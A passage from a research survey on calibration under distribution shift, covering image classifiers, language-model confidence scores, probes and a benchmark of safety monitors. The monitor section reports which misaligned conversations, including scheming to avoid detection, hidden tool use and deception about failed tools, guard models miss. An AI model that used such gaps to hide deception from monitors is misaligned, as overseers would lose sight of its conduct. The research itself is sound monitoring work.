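Another temperature could close the gap, but only for the foggy images. Suppose for simplicity that there are two classes and that all images of one kind get the same confidence. The two logits differ by 1.39 at 80% confidence and by 0.41 at 60%, so the foggy images need a further temperature of 3.4. The same temperature would lower the confidence on clear photographs from 90% to 66%, although 90% of those answers are right.

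*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on heavily corrupted copies of the test images. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 to 0.323. If the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that its mean confidence fell only from about 97% to about 88%.

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) gives an exact formula for the calibration error in one simple case, where a network classifies an item by averaging the features of the items linked to it. If the network is calibrated on its training data, its confidence in an answer is σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), where t is the size of the logit. After a shift, its accuracy on such answers is σ(κt), and dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/κ restores calibration.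 The value of κ depends on how noisy the features are and how often linked items share a class. If that share falls from 90% to 70% and the noise in the average stays the same, the signal in the average halves and κ is 0.5. Answers given with 90% confidence are then right 75% of the time.

In this model, knowing the accuracy on the new data is enough to find κ. Bahi's method estimates that accuracy without labels. It halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets, although a single temperature chosen using the true accuracy worked on all five.

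A more general result explains why good calibration on familiar data need not carry over. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) consider covariate shifts in which the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. They prove that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same after such a shift exactly when the inputs that receive a given confidence are, on average, as likely to be classified correctly as before. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to two kinds of image, and is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of the other. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of these answers are right, which matches the confidence. If the harder kind makes up 90% of the images after a shift, only 68% are right, although the classifier has not changed. Calibration on familiar data therefore depends partly on overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling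 out, and a shift can change how common each is.

The theorem also implies that calibration can survive a large shift, but it did not in the paper's hardest test. Dong and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 61.9% without correction and 61.3% with temperature scaling. Their training method, which uses unlabelled house-number images, reduced it to 21.5%, and calibrating on labelled ones reduced it to 1.0%. Even a few labels are informative. With 100 labelled foggy images, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 5 points, so an engineer would very probably notice a 20-point gap.

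### Graded corruptions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison of how different methods fare as inputs shift. They tested seven:

- the ordinary softmax confidence
- temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout
- deep ensembles of ten networks
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight and averages over samples from it
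- dropout in the last layer only
- SVI in the last layer only

For images, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, each at five strengths, giving 80 altered versions of each test set. The table lists the quartiles of the ECE over these versions. There are no ImageNet figures for full SVI, which was hard to get working at that scale.

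| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
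| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruptions got stronger. Temperature scaling helped throughout, and its lower-quartile calibration error on CIFAR-10 was below the ensemble's. But its advantage shrank on the more strongly corrupted images, where the ensemble did best. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper-quartile calibration error was below the median for temperature scaling.

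Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of this benefit, though enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 continued to help. They also found that doubling the width of a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, dispute that ensembles have a special advantage and report that a larger single network can match their robustness and uncertainty estimates.

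The last-layer methods need little more computation than a single network, but on CIFAR-10 they were no better than uncorrected softmax confidence at the median. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout did roughly as well as temperature scaling. The results may be weak because all the sampled last layers receive the same features. If blur makes a dog's features look like those of a cat, the samples will all tend to predict "cat".

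Tests on other kinds of data ranked the methods less uniformly. Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on ten newsgroups and tested them on posts from ten others, which is a semantic shift. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about these posts than about posts from the training newsgroups.

The advertising data came from Criteo, an online advertising company, and the task was to predict whether a person would click on an advertisement from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To simulate categories that appear and disappear over time, the experimenters replaced categorical values with random ones at a chosen rate. Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, raising the uncorrected network's median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The median was 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.085 for dropout. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, because that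 score also measures how well a model separates clicks from non-clicks.

On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference (SVI) was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but clearly the best when the digits were heavily rotated or translated. It did not keep this lead on CIFAR-10, so a method's success on digits is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

Corrupted images remain a common test. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), for example, reports the ECE of its training method at each strength of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

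One can also use corrupted images to choose the temperature. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupt copies of the labelled calibration images at several strengths and fit a temperature to each copy. For new, unlabelled images, they use the temperature from the copy on which the network's mean confidence is closest to its mean confidence on the new images. In one example, a temperature fitted to pixelated images worked well on images with an elastic distortion. The method relies on confidence and accuracy being related in the same way under both kinds of shift. If pixelation and fog both lower mean confidence to 80%, but accuracy is 75% on the pixelated images and 60% on the foggy ones, the temperature fitted to the pixelated images will be too low for the foggy ones. In a simpler variant, Salvador and colleagues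 fit one temperature to all the corrupted copies together, which worked about as well.

### Natural shifts

Software can corrupt images in even steps, but blur and pixelation may not imitate the changes that a new scanner or hospital brings. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used shifts that were not made by corruption software. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one, the models assessed breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner and then from others. In another, they had to detect cancer in tissue samples from hospitals that stain their slides differently. The remaining tasks covered chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease, wildlife in new locations, new subtypes of familiar categories (two tasks), and a change from photographs to sketches, paintings and other images.

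These shifts often occur together. The chest X-ray datasets differ in their scanners, patients and share of patients who are ill, so the condition Dong and colleagues assume may not hold.

The most effective correction for a single model was to add a few irrelevant images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues took photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the eight tasks, and gave each one a label that divides the probability equally among the classes. They fitted the temperature to the familiar images and the textures together. Adding textures equal to about 10% of the calibration set worked well for most methods and datasets. Plain temperature scaling with these textures was at least as good as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, and it worked on both medical images and photographs.

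The textures work by raising the temperature. A network that classifies a striped texture as a tumour with 99% confidence is penalised heavily when the target is an even split, and a higher temperature reduces the penalty. But the same temperature then applies to every later image, including those that resemble the training data.

In the fog example, a further temperature of 1.6 would lower confidence from 90% to 80% on clear photographs and from 80% to 70% on foggy ones. The model would then be overconfident by 10 points instead of 20 on the foggy photographs, but underconfident by 10 on the clear ones, where it had been calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of their eight datasets, most clearly in the methods that used textures. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often shifted inputs will arrive and how much harm overconfidence does. A hospital about to replace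 its scanner has more reason to accept the trade-off than one that has just collected calibration data.

Changing the training produces a similar trade-off. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated predictions. Among models with no correction after training, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, but often a higher ECE on familiar images. After such a correction, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

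### Ensembles and pretrained networks

Ensembles improved calibration on natural shifts too, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. Each ensemble combined three models drawn at random from those they had trained. However, adding textures to the calibration set often made the ensembles' calibration worse, on shifted images and even more on familiar ones.

The likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree. Suppose three networks give a shifted image probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30% for "dog". Their average is 70%, which may be about right for such images. If textures had raised each network's temperature by a factor of 2, the probabilities would be 75%, 75% and 40%. The average would then be 63%, and the ensemble would be underconfident.

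Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the finished ensemble was better for familiar data on several datasets. An ensemble's average prediction can be underconfident on familiar images. A temperature fitted to the finished ensemble corrects this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on shifted images.

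Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large, varied image collections, were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied. Their higher accuracy accounts for part of their better Brier scores, but their ECE was also better. A comparison of networks of different sizes indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than size. Individual fine-tuned classifiers still benefited from textures, and ensembles whose members were temperature-scaled before being combined gave the best results overall.

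The 2019 and 2025 studies agree on the main points. A correction fitted only to familiar images is not enough under shift, and averaging several networks is among the most reliable remedies. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the studies used different networks and different kinds of shift. Ovadia and colleagues varied the strength of a corruption and showed that calibration worsened as it increased. Differences between hospitals are hard to vary in this way, but Roschewitz and colleagues showed that the remedies work on changes that a deployed classifier might encounter.

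The results differ most on how well a single network can do. In 2019, temperature scaling did clearly worse than ensembles and dropout under strong corruption. Later results suggest that this was partly due to the choice of calibration images, since temperature scaling did much better once some textures were added to the set. It still corrects foggy and clear images by the same single number, so it moves the error between the two groups instead of removing it.

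*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles on a set of realistic distribution shifts and found that combining several models almost always reduced overconfidence but did not always improve calibration, because some ensembles became underconfident. For transformer-based text classifiers, ensembles were almost never better calibrated than the corresponding single model.

### Ranking errors when calibration is poor

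A badly calibrated classifier can still rank its answers well enough for a person to know which ones to check. Suppose that, of 100 foggy photographs, the classifier gives 50 a confidence of 90% and gets 40 of them right, and gives the other 50 a confidence of 70% and gets 20 right. Its accuracy is 60%, its mean confidence is 80% and its ECE is 0.20. But a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability of 0.71, counting ties as half. If a person takes over the less confident half, the classifier's accuracy on the rest is 80%, compared with 60% on all 100. However, an operator who accepted every answer with a confidence above 85%, expecting at least 85% of them to be right, would find that only 80% were.

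*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. In the fog example, a perfect ranking would put no errors among the first 50 images, so the classifier falls 20 points short. Temperature scaling does little to reduce this shortfall, because it doesn't change the order of confidences when there are two classes and seldom changes it much when there are more. To improve the ranking, a method has to add information, for example from other networks or from the features.

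Calibration can also deteriorate more than the ranking does. In the advertising test, Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for how well the predictions separate the outcomes. Most of the deterioration came from calibration. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) found a similar difference in a test of networks that mark shadows in overhead images of new places. It averaged the error over all confidence thresholds for accepting pixels. This average rose by 0.136 on shadow pixels when it counted only right and wrong answers, and by 0.315 when it used a loss that also penalises confidence in a wrong answer. The first measure therefore leaves out more than half of the increase, but the second might lead readers to underestimate how useful the ranking still was.

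But the ranking of predictions by confidence often gets worse too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that classifiers tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue samples from a new hospital fell further short of a perfect ranking as the shift grew. Ovadia and colleagues tested methods on a mix of DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

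*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more complete failure for networks that classify satellite images. Confidence matched correctness on clean images, but on shifted images it no longer reliably showed which answers a person should check. On average, 9.9% of the test samples were confident errors on images whose internal representations had changed greatly. The share was 14% for networks pretrained on satellite images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining on closely related data did not protect against such errors.

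## Experiments on language models' confidence and internal signals

An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of answers, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers have to construct a measure of its confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tried several. One was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer it had proposed was correct. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) worked well on the kinds of question in its training data, and it rose when the prompt included a relevant document. On new kinds of task, it still partly separated the questions a model could answer from those it could not, but it was poorly calibrated.

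### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities give the confidence score that takes the least computation. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the response, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.67. It depends on wording as well as content, because a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris". For a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before its answer, the mean can include only the tokens of the final answer.

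Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals.

Agreement among samples, also called self-consistency, is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. A second model can group answers that mean the same thing.

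A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. It requires access to those activations, and training it usually requires labelled answers.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all four on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of a model with a mathematics or question-answering dataset. AUROC here measures how well each of the four separates right answers from wrong ones.

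| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Probe trained and calibrated on labelled answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence did poorly, even though Zollo and colleagues had chosen the best of ten prompts for eliciting it. Agreement among responses ranked answers best, but it required 100 full responses per question, and it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

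### Calibration training on new tasks

Most tests of language models under distribution shift use questions that differ from the data used to calibrate the confidence score, but these questions may not differ from the pretraining data. The tests therefore mainly show whether a calibration method transfers to new kinds of questions.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight, because nothing yet distinguishes them. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward falls with the squared difference between each confidence and its target, and a further reward for correct answers keeps the model from scoring well by giving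 wrong answers with low confidence.

The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues tested the confidence after answering on held-out mathematics problems and on three other datasets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong). "Before" and "after" refer to the calibration training.

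| Model and test | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
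| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Training on mathematics improved calibration on every other test, so the benefit largely transferred. But on GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 while its AUROC did not change. The model became less confident on these questions overall but no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

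SimpleQA shows that confidence can fall much less than accuracy. The smaller model got 5% of the questions right. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence of about 35%. Its Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by always giving 5% confidence.

Results on familiar questions did not predict which training would transfer. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidences, the smaller model had a slightly better ECE on mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028) but a much worse one on SimpleQA (0.529 instead of 0.296). Rewarding only correct answers, as much reasoning training does, raised the smaller model's ECE on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.609 and left its AUROC at chance.

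Zollo and colleagues tried to calibrate confidence without knowing which answers were right. They sampled two responses to each calibration question and recorded only whether the answers agreed. Across many questions with similar confidence scores, the share of pairs that agree estimates how consistent the model is on such questions. If 70% of pairs agree when the response's token probability is near 0.9, the method replaces 0.9 with 0.7. In another version, a probe first learns to predict agreement from the model's activations. Once calibrated, both versions need only one response per question.

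The table shows the ECE when the calibration questions come from the same dataset as the test questions and when they come from another dataset of the same general kind.

| Method | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
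| Token probability, adjusted by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Probe trained on agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

On mathematics, the adjustment halved the error of token probability when the calibration and test datasets matched and increased it when they did not. The probe was less affected by a mismatch. It also reduced error when the calibration and test problems were in different languages, for example Romance languages and others, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.135 for unadjusted token probability. Results for agreement among 100 fresh samples hardly changed because this method uses no calibration data. This doesn't show that agreement would remain reliable on questions unlike the model's training data.

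### Confidence as the model changes

A confidence score can also become outdated when the model changes. If a model learns a fact during further training, its confidence in the answer should rise. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using checkpoints (saved versions) from the pretraining of three open models. They fine-tuned early checkpoints to state calibrated confidence, then applied the resulting adapter, a small set of weight changes, to later checkpoints.

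Ordinary tests of confidence were misleading. As a control, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues copied an early checkpoint's confidence for each question and used it for later checkpoints, without looking at the later checkpoints' answers. This still gave an AUROC of about 0.83 on TriviaQA, because easy questions tend to stay easy. They therefore made a contrast set of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly. Copied confidence can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one on this set, because it is the same for both.

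On the TriviaQA contrast set, confidence measured by agreement among samples was higher for the right answer than for the wrong one in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Chance is 50%, because ties count as half and facts gained and lost get equal weight. Adapters from early checkpoints scored 61% to 67%, and even those trained on the later checkpoints themselves scored only 67% to 69%. Much of the models' apparent self-knowledge on ordinary tests therefore comes from recognising difficult questions.

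Another experiment, by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, suggests why it is hard to learn a confidence score that tracks what a model knows. They trained one adapter on two checkpoints, with correct labels for the first and random labels for the second. The adapter's AUROC generally fell sharply on the second checkpoint but did not suffer on the first. Many functions can therefore fit the confidence data from one checkpoint yet behave differently after the model changes. Training on several checkpoints with correct labels usually improved the results.

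Post-training changes confidence too. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. The first version imitated a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the second received rewards for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own attempts and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token (on-policy distillation).

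The confidence score measures how concentrated the probabilities for the next token are. Before the model starts reasoning, the score can be used to predict whether it will solve the problem. After many attempts, one can take a majority vote among the most confident tenth. The table shows averages across four mathematics tests.

| Version | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy of a vote among all attempts | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% |
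| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to have more concentrated probabilities on problems it later failed, yet its confidence in finished attempts was the most useful of the four. Distillation had the opposite effect, and late in its reasoning the distilled model could be more confident on wrong attempts than on right ones. For the fine-tuned model, confidence was most useful during reasoning. Stopping its least confident attempts early, which cut token use to 30% of the original, raised accuracy on a 2024 competition from 18.8% to 26.9%. Engineers who retrain a model therefore have to check again where its confidence is informative, even if the test questions have not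 changed.

### Features for known and unknown names

All these scores come from correlations with right and wrong answers. To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on an internal signal, researchers change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that distinguish known from unknown names in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Among these directions, they searched for ones active mainly on known names or mainly on unknown names.

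Some directions in the middle layers distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. One was active on a misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on an invented player called Wilson Brown, but not on the real Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles, and the "known" directions less often. This is direct evidence of a signal for material outside the training data, though some titles may have matched older text.

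Ferrando and colleagues next intervened in the chat version of the smaller model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations raised refusals to almost 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice the usual length of the activations, so they repeated the test with ten random directions as a control. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses that direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

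The directions came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so chat training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network, which need that attention to retrieve the associated facts.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers as an assistant, features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model stated that he played chess. They suggest that some natural errors arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model can't retrieve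 the fact. Even a perfect signal of whether a name is familiar would miss such errors, because the name is familiar and only the fact is missing.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions with an option to abstain. The paper measured confidence as the model's probability for its best answer relative to its probability for abstaining, and computed a direction from the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when its activations were moved furthest toward low confidence along this direction, and on 7.0% when they were moved furthest toward high confidence. Because the confidence measure included the probability of abstaining, the direction may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

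*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found two directions in Gemma 4 31B, one that correlated with the model's stated confidence and one that correlated with a calibrated score from its token probabilities. It then removed what the two had in common. Steering the model towards low confidence along what remained of the stated-confidence direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The model's decision to answer therefore depends partly on a signal that its token probabilities do not contain, and this signal may reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

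### Whether probes transfer

If a model has internal signals about what it can answer, a probe may be able to read them, but it may also learn shortcuts that work only for its training questions. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared linear probes on 19 kinds of features. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. (The first column of results averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B.)

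| Features given to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average activations | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the response | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Variation of activations across layers, with output entropy | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average of the highest token probabilities | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

The features that did best on familiar questions lost most of their advantage when the format changed. Probes using attention features did nearly as well on a new dataset in the same format as on the original, but fell almost to chance on a new format. The compressed measure of variation across layers transferred much better, presumably because it gives the probe less detail about the task. The ranking of features changed considerably with Gemma 3 12B, so this measure's lead does not hold in general.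 Larger and more flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on the seven datasets to longer texts about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects. One language model split these texts into separate claims, and another labelled each claim as true or false. Across eight subjects, the probe that used variation across layers had an average AUROC of 0.681 for Qwen-3-8B, 0.591 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.660 for Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy of the output probabilities, which needs no training, scored 0.682, 0.606 and 0.662. The probe still separated true claims from false ones better than chance, but no better than this simple score.

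They also read the activations of a different model as it processed the same text, and these activations were often about as useful as those of the model that wrote the text. A probe may therefore be detecting a representation of a claim's plausibility that language models generally share. Such a probe can help find errors, but its success is weaker evidence that a particular model represents the limits of its own knowledge.

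### Monitors for unforeseen failures

Developers often use a guard model, a separate classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations, to flag a language model's unsafe conversations. The guard model may miss a kind of failure absent from its training examples, but an OOD detector might catch it because the conversation looks unusual.

This idea is hard to test with existing guard models because their training data may already cover any failure a researcher can think of. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven types of failure. The pretraining data may still contain examples of these types, but the guard models never learned to label them unsafe. Their paper, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, calls the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment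 Out Of Distribution).

They combined the guard model with detectors by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

One detector measures the conversation's perplexity under a model trained on safe conversations. Another measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table shows what share of unsafe conversations the monitors caught using Gemma 2 9B.

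| Failure held out of training | Guard model | With both detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

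The reported average detection rate across eight test sets is 38.8% for the guard model alone, 44.8% with the Mahalanobis detector and 45.7% with both detectors. One of the eight sets contains familiar unsafe conversations, of which the monitors catch about 91%. On the other seven, which are held-out failures, the average rises from 31% for the guard model alone to 39% with both detectors.

The improvement came from four of the seven types. Insecure code and deception about tools remained almost undetected. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one false sentence about a failed tool call has little effect on a long conversation's score. An ensemble of five guard models was no better than one, because their outputs were highly correlated.

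As a control, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%. The combined system flagged only 1.8% of the insecure-code conversations, so the detector was far more sensitive to a harmless change of language than to a harmful change in what the code did.

Such false alarms matter even when the unusual conversations are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 safe conversations, 100 of them in Swahili. The monitor would raise about 98 false alarms on the Swahili conversations and 99 on the other 9,900, so 1% of the conversations would cause about half the false alarms. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the Swahili false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. This fix needs few examples, but someone first has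 to notice the group and check that it is harmless.

Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and all the methods they compared across these sizes improved with larger models. The best combination of guard model and detector at 1.5 billion parameters matched or exceeded the guard model alone at 32 billion. This is a strong practical argument for adding a detector, though three sizes are too few to show how far the trend continues.

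### Signals that the model does not report

A user who can't inspect activations or pay for many samples has to rely on what the model writes about its own confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered test of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions but mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

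In another of their tests, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current minimum age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probability comes from life tables. With a margin of one year, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. The difficulty should have been obvious from the question, so the models could have seen that confidence should be low without knowing anything about their own limits. Reasoning models were much better calibrated across the whole test, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

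Models also tend to state only a few confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and gave high values to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward did not remove this tendency. After this training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a difficult mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

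The cause is partly mathematical. If the model writes confidence value i with probability π_i, the expected reward J changes with that value's logit η_i as

∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J)

where u_i is the average reward for writing that value. Suppose a model writes "20%" once in 1,000 responses and "90%" in half of them. For the same difference from the average reward, training changes the logit for "20%" only one five-hundredth as fast. Wang, Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned models on examples spread evenly over the confidence values, and this improved both calibration and discrimination after reinforcement learning.

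These results suggest that models often have information about their errors that they don't report. In the tests by Finlay and colleagues, calibration training made the smaller model much better at ranking its mathematics answers, while its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The model could already solve most of the problems, and training mainly taught it to report which answers were doubtful. On GPQA, the same training did not improve the ranking. Either the model lacked the information there, or it had learned to report it only for mathematics, and stated confidence alone can't show which.

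## Comparisons across model sizes: detecting unfamiliar inputs

Feng and colleagues found that their monitors for language models improved as the models grew. The same is plausible for other networks, because a network that sorts photographs into thousands of categories, or predicts the next word in every kind of text, must distinguish many more features of its inputs than a cat-dog classifier, and a larger network has room to represent more distinctions. A distance score can then use differences that a network trained on a smaller task would not need to represent.

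### Gains from larger pretrained networks

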